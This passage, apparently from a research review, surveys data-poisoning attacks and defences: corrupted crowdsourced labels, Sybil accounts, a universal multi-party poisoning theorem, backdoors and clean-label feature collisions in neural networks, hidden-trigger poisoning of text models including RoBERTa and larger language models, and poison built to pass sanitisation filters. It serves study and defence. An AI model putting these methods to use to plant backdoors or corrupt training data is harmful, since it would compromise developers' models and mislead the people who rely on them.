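| Weather (temperatures in US cities) | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 | 100 |

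The error measures the shift the attack causes, not the distance from the truth, so it is zero before the attack. On the Emotion data, 10% malicious workers raised the error under CRH to 93.69, a squared value that corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. The experiment allowed only one malicious worker per target text, alongside ten honest ones. To cause the same shift in a plain average, that worker would have had to give a value more than 100 points from the honest average. Malicious workers who gave random values raised the error only slightly.

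Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences:

- Median-of-Weighted-Average (MWA) sorts the values for an item, splits them into four or five groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. A few extreme values then affect only the outer groups, not the median.
- Maximize Influence of Estimation (MIE) measures how much the final values would change without each worker. It removes the most influential workers and runs CRH on the rest.

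Both defences reduced the error, and MIE reduced it more. But MIE requires the requester to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. If the requester were wrong, MIE would remove honest workers with unusual opinions. MWA doesn't require this knowledge, but it becomes less reliable as the share of malicious workers grows. Fang and colleagues present most of their results as graphs. The only error they state for a defended system is 14.57 (a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees), for MWA on the Weather data with 30% malicious workers.

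Fang and colleagues tested both defences, MWA and MIE, against malicious values that they had either computed to attack CRH or GTM or set to the maximum. An attacker who knew which defence was in use could compute values to attack it and might do more damage. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues trained a model on the corrupted labels, so their results show how far the labels move but not how much this would harm a model's performance.

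### Sybil accounts

One person can make up a large share of a small crowd by running several accounts, known as Sybils. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues) gives an example with five accounts, three of them Sybils that usually give the same answer. When answers are scored against the majority vote, an honest worker who answered all six of their questions correctly appears to have got only two right, while a Sybil with mostly wrong answers appears to have got all six right. A reliability estimate that starts from the majority vote would start with these reversed scores.

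Yuan and colleagues proposed looking for accounts that answer alike. If two workers share n questions, their similarity is

S = R · (agreements − disagreements) / n, where R = 2 / (1 + θ^(−n)) − 1

The factor R grows from 0 towards 1 as the number of shared questions rises, so a single matching answer has little weight. With θ = 1.3, R is 0.13 for one shared question and 0.37 for three. The platform merges the most similar workers into groups and judges each group by a few questions with known answers. This takes far fewer questions than judging every worker separately. The defence tolerates some random noise in the Sybils' answers, but Yuan and colleagues excluded strategic attackers. They suggested using other information, such as user profiles, to catch them. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a later system whose labels stayed accurate against strategic Sybils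 even with few known answers.

Recent work on federated learning suggests that looking for similar accounts can backfire. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model by sending updates to its parameters instead of their data. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Sybils that each added independent random noise to their updates. The noise made their updates less similar to one another than the honest hospitals' updates were, because the honest ones reflected the same medical facts. Five Sybils, a third of the participants, held about a third of the total weight after ten rounds and all of it by round 26. Other robust methods withstood the attack as long as Sybils were a minority. Honest labellers who know the right answers also resemble one another, so defences that look for similar accounts could fail in the same way on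 bought labels.

### Test questions, reputation and limits per account

The most common check on paid workers is to mix in test questions, or gold questions, whose answers the requester already knows. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, explain that requesters keep the set small because experts usually write the answers, and because the requester pays for every worker's answer to a test question, though it adds nothing to the dataset. The same test questions therefore go to many workers.

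Colluding workers can exploit this repetition. Suppose a job has 1,000 ordinary questions that each need five answers, and 20 test questions. Each of 250 workers answers 20 ordinary questions and 5 test questions. If 25 of the workers compare the questions they received, they will have seen each test question about six times on average, and each ordinary question 0.5 times.

 

Checco and colleagues built a browser plug-in that helps workers spot test questions by sending a fingerprint of each question to a shared server. The server groups near-identical fingerprints and flags questions that recur unusually often as likely tests, so it can recognise a test question even if the requester changes it slightly each time. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. A malicious group could use the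 flags to answer the test questions correctly and lie on the rest. Checco et al., in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, found the most common countermeasures ineffective in practical scenarios.

The colluders in the shoe example would not need to recognise the test questions. If 5% of the test questions show the company's banners, a colluder has a 60% chance of answering ten test questions correctly, compared with 11% for an honest worker who is right 80% of the time. Software can also pass some checks for a worker. Pei and Yue (2022) presented a model that answers attention checks, which are multiple-choice questions meant to catch workers who are not reading.

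Requesters can also rely on a worker's reputation from earlier jobs. *WorkerRep* (2020), a proposal for a crowdsourcing platform where workers evaluate one another, lists the main problems with reputation: new workers have no record, one person can open many accounts, and a group can collude to raise its own scores or lower other people's. An attacker can also earn a good reputation through honest work and then give false answers on the job they are targeting.

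The same problems arise when AI models do the evaluating. *Fortytwo* (2025) proposes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers. Its software tracks how often each participant places another in the top half, which should happen slightly more than half the time by chance. If the rate exceeds a set threshold, the software sharply reduces the weight of rankings between those participants. Colluders could stay below the threshold by favouring one another only on a few important questions.

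Limiting how many items each account may label reduces the damage one account can do. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the attack grew stronger as each malicious worker labelled more items. An attacker can get round the limit by using more Sybil accounts, although each account then has fewer labels with which to gain weight. The limit also gives the requester less evidence about each honest worker.

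### When most workers are malicious

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a requester can select good items even when most of the workers rating them are malicious. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Leslie Valiant who introduced malicious errors in 1985.) Their proof makes these assumptions:

- A known fraction r of the workers is reliable, and r may be well below one half.
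- Reliable workers make independent errors and roughly agree with the requester about which items are better. Some may be harsher than others.
- The remaining workers may collude, know how the reliable workers behave and give any ratings they like.
- Each worker rates randomly assigned items, and the requester personally rates a few random items after everyone else has finished.

The requester's own ratings are essential. If only a third of the workers are reliable, the malicious workers can form two more groups of the same size that rate exactly as the reliable group does, but with the items shuffled. All three groups are then equally consistent, and the requester cannot tell from the workers' ratings which one is honest. Kearns and Li's attacker exploited the same kind of symmetry, and here too the solution is information from outside the data. The requester chooses which items to check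 after the workers have rated them, so workers cannot recognise those items as they can test questions.

The reliable workers make up a fraction r of the crowd, and there can be at most 1/r separate groups of that size. The requester could therefore check each large group against a few of their own ratings and keep the best. But two workers will rarely have rated the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues solved this problem by estimating a complete table of which items each worker would place among the best. They chose the table that best fits the observed ratings while limiting how many different patterns its rows can contain. Each row can select only a fixed share of the items, so a spammer who gives top ratings to half the items gains no extra influence. The requester then scores the rows against their own ratings and combines the best rows.

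Suppose the requester wants to keep the best fraction q of the items, with an average quality at most ε below the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The method succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are on the order of

requester: log( 1/(r·q·ε) ) / (q·ε²)  each worker: 1 / (q·r³·ε⁴)

Neither number grows with the size of the dataset. If a third of the workers are reliable, half of the items are to be kept, ε is 0.1 and the unstated constants are taken as 1, the requester must rate about 800 items and each worker about 540,000. The requester's number is close to the minimum that any method would need, but no paid labeller would rate 540,000 items. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the workers' number is probably not optimal, so a better method or analysis might reduce it. The result proves that requesters can tolerate a malicious majority, but it does not give them a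 practical procedure for doing so.

The guarantee also covers only average quality. With ε = 0.1, up to a tenth of the selected items could be worthless even if flawless ones were available, and colluders could try to get the items they care about into that tenth. The shoe company's banners made up only 5% of the images.

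## Universal and targeted attacks, 2017–2020

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a requester can get good data on average from a mostly malicious crowd, but an attacker may need only one wrong verdict. In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) proved that an attacker who controls some of the contributors can make a particular failure more likely if the model has some chance of failing that way without an attack. The attack is universal because it works against any method of learning from many contributors and for any such failure. In the same years, other researchers built targeted attacks on neural networks that needed far less poison but depended on how the victim trained the network.

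### Raising the chance of any failure

In the theorem, m parties take turns submitting training examples, and a fixed procedure turns the whole sequence into a model. Each party has its own distribution of honest examples. Before training starts, the attacker picks k parties to control and may then alter a share p of the data that each of them submits. With p = 1, the attacker chooses all of it. (Formally, p limits the total variation distance between the malicious and the honest distribution of each submission, which is the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two.)

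The failure can be any yes-or-no property of the finished model, such as letting one shoe company's banner past an ad-blocker, or misclassifying more than a tenth of all images. If this failure has probability μ without an attack, the attacker can raise it to

μ^(1 − p·k/m)

apart from a small shortfall ε, which the attacker can reduce by computing for longer.

Suppose the ad-blocker has a 1% chance of letting the banner through. An attacker who fully controls half the parties raises this to 0.01^0.5, or 10%. An attacker who fully controls a tenth of them raises it to 0.01^0.9, or about 1.6%.

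| Parties controlled | Share of their data altered (p) | Failure chance, initially 1% | Failure chance, initially 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 1.005% | 5.015% |
| 1 in 10 | all | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 2 | half | 3.2% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | all | 10% | 22% |

The attacker submits only examples that the party could have submitted honestly, so if the honest labels are always correct, the malicious ones are too. As with Kearns and Li's limit, a filter counts as part of the learning procedure, so adding one may change μ, but the formula still applies with the new μ. This theorem holds for every distribution of the data, whereas their limit holds for a worst-case distribution.

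### How the attacker chooses each example

The attack is online, meaning that the attacker must choose each example knowing only the data submitted so far. When it is a controlled party's turn, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw an example as the honest party would, then simulate all later submissions as if every party were honest.
2. Train a model on the real data so far, the drawn example and the simulated data.
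3. If the model fails in the chosen way, submit the drawn example. Otherwise, discard it and the simulated data, and start again.

The attacker doesn't need to know the future data, because the simulations show what it is likely to be. A draw that makes the failure likelier survives the third step more often. If F is the chance of failure before the draw and F(x) is the chance after example x, the attacker submits x with probability

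(honest probability of x) · F(x) / F

An example that doubles the chance of failure therefore appears twice as often as it would in honest data.

In a simplified example, an ad-blocker learns from only three screenshots. It will let the shoe company's banner through if at least two of them contain a holiday photograph that resembles the banner. One in five honest screenshots contains such a photograph, correctly labelled "not an ad". The first contributor is honest and happens to send one, the second is the attacker, and the third is honest.

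If the second contributor were also honest, the chance of failure at this point would be 36%. The attacker draws a second screenshot and simulates the third. If the second contains a lookalike photograph, the attacker submits it, because failure is then certain. The attacker submits any other screenshot only if the simulated third one contains a lookalike, which happens 20% of the time, and otherwise draws again. The attacker therefore sends a lookalike with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 56%, instead of 20%, and the chance of failure rises to 64%. The attacker could do better in this small example by always sending a lookalike, but the randomised strategy gives a bound that holds for every learner.

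### Where the exponent comes from

Mahloujifar and colleagues adapted the strategy from cryptographic research on protocols that let people who distrust one another toss a coin together. A dishonest participant wants the coin to land heads, which here corresponds to the model failing. Earlier universal poisoning attacks assumed that the attacker controls each example independently with some probability. That assumption does not fit contributors, because an attacker who takes over a contributor controls all of that contributor's examples.

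The proof compares the probability of each possible dataset with and without the attack. If the attacker controlled every example, only datasets that lead to the failure would remain, and each would be 1/μ times as likely as before. Now suppose the attacker controls a random group of k parties and alters a share p of their data, so that each example has a chance q = p·k/m of being under the attacker's control. Across the possible groups, a failing dataset becomes (1/μ)^q times as likely on geometric average. The ordinary average is at least as large as the geometric one. The failing datasets had a total probability of μ, so their new total is at least

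μ · (1/μ)^q = μ^(1 − q)

This is an average over groups of parties, so at least one group must reach the bound. The proof doesn't identify that group, and an attacker limited to particular accounts may achieve less, or nothing if the learner ignores the data from those accounts.

### What the universal attack requires

The attack can only make a failure more likely if it is already possible. If μ is zero, it stays at zero, so the theorem does not contradict proofs that some learners can withstand a limited amount of poison. Making a failure rarer also helps the developer. If its initial chance is one in a million, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker with half the parties can raise it to one in a thousand.

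The attacker must also be able to draw samples from every party's honest distribution and work out what the learner would do with them. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing it to cryptography, where security is defined against an adversary who has anything that might leak. For a yes-or-no failure, the proof also requires that training involves no randomness or that the attacker knows the random numbers. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and uses the data in random order, so the theorem as proved does not cover a developer who keeps those random choices secret.

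The claim that the attack runs in polynomial time is correct in the theoretical sense but says little about practice. The theorem gives a running time polynomial in M/ε, where M is the total length of the submitted data. The detailed proof appears in an earlier version, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018). For n examples in total, it allows the attacker this many redraws for each controlled example:

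16 · ln(2n/ε) / (ε²·μ²)

This number also depends on μ, which the stated running time omits, so rarer failures require more redraws. With 10,000 examples and with μ and ε both at 1%, the worst-case allowance is about 23 billion redraws per example, each including a complete training run. As long as the chance of failure is 1%, the attacker needs about 100 redraws on average, but even 100 training runs for every submitted example would take a lot of computation with a large network. Mahloujifar and colleagues report no experiments.

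The guarantee is also weak for indiscriminate attacks. The attacker can raise the average error by at least p·k/(2m) · ν, where ν is the variance of the model's error across honestly gathered datasets. If the error has a standard deviation of one percentage point, controlling half the parties guarantees an increase of only 0.0025 percentage points.

An attacker with a tiny share of the data is guaranteed almost no effect by the theorem. With one party in 1,000, the guaranteed effect is to raise a 1% chance of failure to 1.005%. Attackers who exploit how a particular kind of model learns can do far better than this minimum, and neural networks turned out to be easy to exploit.

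### Triggers with false labels

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors into neural networks that classified handwritten digits and US street signs. They added a pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label. The street-sign network then classified a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. On the developer's validation images, the backdoored networks performed as well as the best networks trained on clean data.

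Gu and colleagues considered a developer who pays someone else to train the network. An attacker who does the training can use any amount of poisoned data and can interfere with the training itself. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied what a contributor could do by adding a few examples to the training set, with no access to the system. In their face recognition experiments, around 50 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

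Such a small number of poisoned images can be enough because honest images hardly ever contain the trigger. In the attack on SpamBayes, honest emails containing "invoice" partly offset the malicious ones. If no honest image contains the trigger, however, every training image that does has the attacker's label. Adding a million more honest images doesn't change this, which suggests that the number of poisoned images may matter more than their share of the training data.

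### Poisoning a network with one correctly labelled image

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described an attack that needs neither false labels nor a trigger added to the input later. The attacker wants the network to misclassify one particular image, the target, but cannot alter that image. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply submit the target with the wrong label. If the labels must be correct, the attacker has to mislead the network through an image of something else.

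A neural network processes an image in layers. The next-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses a linear boundary to divide the space of features into classes. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attacker picks a base image *b* from the class that the target *t* should end up in, and computes the poison image

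p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features of image x. The first term is small when the network "sees" the poison as it sees the target, and the second is small when the poison looks like the base image to a person. The number β sets the balance between them. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

To find the poison, the attacker starts with the base image and repeats two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base image.

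Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the base is one of a dog. The poison looks like the dog, so a reviewer correctly labels it "dog". But its features lie next to those of the fish, on the fish side of the boundary. To fit the label, training moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained by someone else and retrains only its last layer for a new task. They retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a widely available image network, on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. They assumed that the attacker knew the network and its parameters but not the developer's training data. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and one added poison image, and the attack succeeded every time.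 An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task. For comparison, if each of the 1,801 images came from a different party, then under the universal theorem one party could raise a 1% chance of failure only to about 1.003%.

When the poisoned network made a mistake, it gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, but accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

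The 100% success rate depends on favourable conditions, because the retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 examples and could therefore fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker cannot generally expect the same result on transfer learning.

### When the whole network can change

A single poison image failed when Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train. They tried to make a small network classify an airplane as a frog, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Before retraining, the poison frog and the target airplane had nearly the same features. Retraining corrected this flaw, which the attack relied on, by changing the early layers so that the poison had the features of a frog again while the airplane kept those of an airplane. The boundary between the two classes hardly moved.

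To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison image, at up to 30% opacity, and made 50 poison images from 50 different base images. The target's features then moved towards the base class along with those of the poison images, because the network did not learn features that separated the target from all 50 at once. In 30 trials aimed at getting a bird classified as a dog, 50 poison images, about 0.1% of the training images, succeeded about 60% of the time. Fewer images or a fainter copy of the target lowered the success rate. Leaving out the feature collision, the blending or the variety of base images made the attack unreliable.

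The attack worked better on unusual targets. It succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. Few clean training examples resemble an unusual target, so there is less clean data to counteract the poison. A spam filter's score for a rare word is easier to change for the same reason.

Shafahi and colleagues say that a labeller would almost certainly label the blended frogs correctly, although the copy of the target becomes noticeable at 50% opacity. The network was also weak, with a test accuracy of 74.5%, and had been trained on the unpoisoned images before the poisoned ones were added.

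### Text that never mentions its trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked models that process text. They used ordinary phrases as triggers, such as a film title or the name of a phone, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anyone's input. If a company used a poisoned model to measure opinions on social media, anyone writing about the phone would activate the backdoor.

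The simplest version of the attack requires no knowledge of the model. Wallace and colleagues wrote 50 negative sentences containing the trigger, labelled them "positive" and added them to the training data of a sentiment classifier. The classifier was RoBERTa, a language model that they trained further on 67,439 examples from film reviews. The attack worked on all 100 test sentences for each of three triggers, including the phrase "this talentless actor".

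A developer who noticed the problem could search the training data for the phrase and delete the poison. Wallace and colleagues therefore also designed poison that shares no token with the trigger. This is again a bilevel problem, and they approximated the training of the victim's model by a single step:

θ' = θ − η · (gradient of the training loss on honest data and poison)

Here η is the step size. The attacker wants the updated parameters θ' to give a low loss on a separate set of sentences that contain the trigger and are paired with the attacker's label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the poison text shows which changes to the text would lower the loss.

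A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so the attack replaces one token at a time. It uses the gradient to pick the 50 most promising replacements, tests each one and keeps the best. It starts with sentences that contain the trigger and continues until no token of the trigger is left. To make the poison work on a model whose parameters the attacker doesn't know, Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradient over several models trained from different random starting points and for different lengths of time. They then tested the poison on newly trained models.

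With 50 such examples, the success rate for the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die" was 49%. They also tested two other kinds of model:

- They trained a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 hidden-trigger examples, nearly 20% of its texts about the "Apple iPhone" were negative, according to their own reading of 100 samples.
- They trained a translation model on 160,239 pairs of German and English sentences, to make it translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". With 150 poisoned pairs, some of them repeats, it did so in over 40% of 36 test sentences. They allowed the word "coffee" in this poison, but not "iced" or "hot". When the poison contained the whole phrase, just over 30 pairs were enough for 100%.

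| Experiment | Poison count | Share of training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish, last layer retrained (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Bird as dog, whole network retrained (Shafahi and colleagues) | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Film reviews, trigger visible (Wallace and colleagues) | 50 | 0.07% | 100% |
| Film reviews, trigger hidden (Wallace and colleagues) | 50 | 0.07% | 49% |
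| Reddit comments, trigger hidden (Wallace and colleagues) | 150 | 0.3% | nearly 20% |
| Translation, trigger partly hidden (Wallace and colleagues) | 150 | 0.09% | over 40% |

With the same number of poison examples, an attack succeeds much less often when the trigger is hidden. The hidden-trigger examples often contain phrases that are not fluent English, and some of the film reviews still read as negative despite their "positive" label. A careful human reviewer might therefore catch examples that a search for the trigger would miss.

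### Why accuracy tests miss these attacks

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the honest data. Suppose 10,000 test sentences include ten that mention the film, all of them negative, and the poisoned classifier gets half of those wrong. The five extra mistakes lower its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. Retraining from a different random starting point could easily change the accuracy by more than that. In the sentiment experiments of Wallace and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary examples never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

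The poison leaves the model's other predictions intact because training still rewards correct answers on the honest examples, so no drop in accuracy reveals the attack. A large network has enough adjustable parameters to keep those answers and also learn an exception. If the trigger appears in no honest example, the exception doesn't conflict with any of them. In a feature collision, the exception conflicts only with the few images whose features resemble the target's.

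Shafahi and colleagues note that their attack also gets past defences that judge training examples by their effect on accuracy, as RONI does. Other defences look for poison in the training data itself. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), for example, checks whether an image's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space.

### Whether the attacks survive a different training set-up

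An attacker rarely knows exactly how the victim will train the model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated four published attacks on CIFAR-10 and then changed the conditions. Besides feature collisions, they tested:

- The convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poison images in feature space.
- The clean-label backdoor, which first alters images so that the network finds them hard to classify by their content, and then adds the trigger, so that the network comes to rely on the trigger.
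- The hidden-trigger backdoor, which gives ordinary-looking training images the features of an image that contains the trigger, so that the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

They stayed close to each attack's original conditions at first, and averaged 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and classes.

| Attack | Poison count | Share of training images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
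| Feature collision | 50 | 0.1% | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 1% | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 1% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 1.6% | 69% |

The success rates fell sharply under more realistic conditions. Most developers use data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each image. This reduced the success rate of feature collisions from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Carefully computed pixel patterns probably lose much of their effect when the image shifts. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to as little as 18% on ResNet-18, a more modern network than the one in the original experiments. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the most common training method for image classifiers, were also harder to poison than those in the original tests.

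Some of the poisoned images were visibly altered. The feature-collision attack produced one unrecognisable "cat", and the convex polytope attack produced an extremely noisy "airplane". When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 8 steps out of 255, every attack became less effective. Several of the original tests had also made the attacker's task artificially easy by retraining the network on images it had already seen.

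Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the common practice of comparing attacks by poisoning rate. They found that an attack's success rate at a given percentage of poison can vary greatly with the size of the dataset. Success at poisoning 1% of a 500-image dataset, or five images, is therefore little evidence that an attack would work at 1% of a large one.

Attackers have a partial answer to the problem of an unknown network. A feature collision computed for one network often fails on another, because the second network gives the same images different features. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, computed the poison against several networks at once. They developed the convex polytope attack for this purpose. It looks for poison images x_1 to x_J whose features, with suitable weights, average out to those of the target:

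f(t) ≈ c_1·f(x_1) + … + c_J·f(x_J), where the weights c_j are not negative and add up to 1

If the last layer puts all the poison images on one side of its linear boundary, any such average lies on that side as well. The poison only has to surround the target rather than collide with it, which is more likely to work in an unfamiliar network. Wallace and colleagues used several models for the same reason, although these shared a design and differed only in their random starting points and training time. An attacker could also include random flips and crops when computing the poison. But the convex polytope attack's fall to 19% shows that poison prepared for an unknown network can still fail when training changes in other ways.

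The objection is much weaker for attacks that don't need finely tuned poison. Data augmentation disrupts an arrangement of pixels computed for one network, but it does not similarly disrupt a sentence that contains the trigger phrase and carries the wrong label. The 50 handwritten sentences in the film-review experiment required no knowledge of the victim's parameters, and they worked every time. All of these experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards, but the simple approach has since worked on much larger language models. In 2025, Souly and colleagues poisoned such models with 250 documents that also contained their trigger openly.

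## Filtering and certified training, 2017–2022

A developer who filters training data assumes that poison must look unusual to affect the model. If a malicious example closely resembles honest examples with the same label, the model should learn much the same from it as from them. An attacker who wants to change the model therefore has to submit something different, so deleting whatever looks unusual should remove the poison.

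From 2017 on, researchers tested this assumption against attackers who knew the filter. Others dropped the assumption and designed training methods that withstand a limited number of malicious examples, whatever those examples look like. The experiments used linear classifiers and small image networks, which are now outdated, but the mathematical limits do not depend on model size.

### A bound on the damage after outlier removal

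Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated the most damage that any indiscriminate attack could do once a filter had removed the outliers. (This is the Jacob Steinhardt who had co-written the proof about crowds with a malicious majority.) They combined two filters for data with two classes. Both use the centroid of each class, which is the average of its examples:

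- The sphere filter removes an example that lies too far from the centroid of its class.
- The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids, and removes an example that lies too far from its own centroid in that direction.

If μ_y is the centroid of class y and μ_−y that of the other class, an example (x, y) passes both filters when

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y and |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

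where r_y and s_y are the thresholds. The examples that pass form an allowed region F. The attacker sees the n honest examples and adds ε·n malicious ones, anywhere in F. The bound follows in three steps:

1. If the dataset is large and the model does not overfit, its loss on new inputs is close to its average loss on the honest training examples.
2. A loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only raise the total. The total therefore limits the honest part.
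3. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total. That total cannot be higher than the total for any other parameters, including a cautious choice that does reasonably well on every point in F.

Together these give

worst-case loss ≲ min over θ of [ average honest loss at θ + ε · (largest loss at θ of any point in F) ]

A dataset is safe if a single model can fit the honest data and also keep the loss small everywhere in the allowed region. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the honest data and a loss of at most 0.2 at every allowed point. With 30 malicious examples for every 100 honest ones, the bound on the loss is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error is at most about 9%. If the region contained points with a loss of 10, just 3 malicious examples per 100 honest ones would raise the bound to 0.33.

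The result is approximate. It assumes that training and test loss are close, and that the filter does not delete honest examples the model needs. It also requires a convex loss, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum, so it does not apply to neural networks.

To compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly found the allowed point with the highest loss and adjusted the model to lower the loss on it and on the honest data. The points they found along the way also make up an attack, so they could compare the bound with the damage from real poison. They tried this on support vector machines:

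| Dataset | Honest examples | Features | Malicious examples per 100 honest | Error without poison | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 30 | 1% | 4% (certified: 7%) |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30 | 1% | 4% (certified: 10%) |
| IMDB reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3 | 12% | 23% |

Error on the image datasets was far below the theoretical worst case. Kearns and Li's formula implies that 30 malicious examples per 100 honest ones force an error of 30% on some data distributions. The two kinds of digit are so distinct that an attacker can do little harm with examples that pass the filters.

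The reviews are much easier to attack because they have many features, one for each word, and most words don't affect the classification. Honest reviews differ from their centroid in many of these irrelevant words, so the sphere has to be wide to include them. An attacker can then use the whole permitted distance on a few words that do matter. The two centroids are also close together, which makes the slab filter less useful.

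In these tests the filter used the true centroids, which no real developer knows. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centroids from the poisoned data instead, the image datasets were still safe with up to 5 malicious examples per 100 honest ones. With 30 per 100, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The attack on the digits put nearly all the poison in one place, which pulled the centroid towards it and turned the line between the centroids. The slab filter then no longer removed points in that place.

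Computing the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences during design, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

### Poison that passes the filters

A year later, the same three researchers defeated these filters and three others with a small amount of poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and the slab. The others worked as follows:

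- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples that it fits worst.
- The subspace filter uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and removes examples that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter removes examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

These three filters are all vulnerable to small groups of similar malicious examples, which can make one another look legitimate. If the attacker puts all the poison in one or two places, every malicious example has close neighbours. The cluster also pulls the main directions of variation towards itself, and the model is more likely to fit it, since fitting one member means fitting them all. Deleting exact duplicates would not solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

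Clustering malicious examples does not get them past the sphere and slab filters, which depend on the centroids. But a few malicious examples barely move a centroid, so the attacker can calculate the allowed region in advance and place the examples inside it.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, any parameters an attacker can produce with some number of malicious examples can also be produced by placing the same number at just two points, one in each class. Clustered poison can therefore do as much damage as poison spread over the best positions. In a support vector machine, each malicious example that affects the solution pushes the parameters in the direction y·x, so ten such examples of one class have the same total effect as ten copies of their average. If the allowed region is convex, it also contains that average.

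The attacker still has to choose the two points, which is the bilevel problem again. One of the three attacks in the paper gets round it by choosing the result first. The attacker trains a model on the honest data plus some test examples with flipped labels. This gives "decoy" parameters θ_d, which make many mistakes on new inputs but still fit the honest training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for allowed poison that makes these parameters the outcome of training. At the lowest point of a convex loss the gradient is zero, so the poison must satisfy

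(sum of loss gradients at θ_d on honest data) + (sum of loss gradients at θ_d on poison) = 0

The decoy attack takes far less computation than following the gradient through repeated training, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2012. On a collection of Enron emails, the decoy attack reached an error of 17% in 27 seconds, while an improved version of the gradient method needed 286 minutes.

The attacks added 3 malicious examples for every 100 honest ones. The table gives the error against whichever of the five filters worked best:

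| Dataset | Poison count | Error without poison | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or legitimate | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 390 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Each filter deleted about 210 of the Enron emails, enough to remove all 124 malicious ones, but most of the emails it deleted were not malicious. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed against the filters, so a filter can look effective until an attacker takes it into account.

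Even the loss filter did not stop the attack, because the attacker can choose only poison that fits the decoy parameters well. Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any one example, made the attack more damaging when the defender used the sphere filter. The model was less able to fit both the poison and the honest data, so it fitted the honest data less well.

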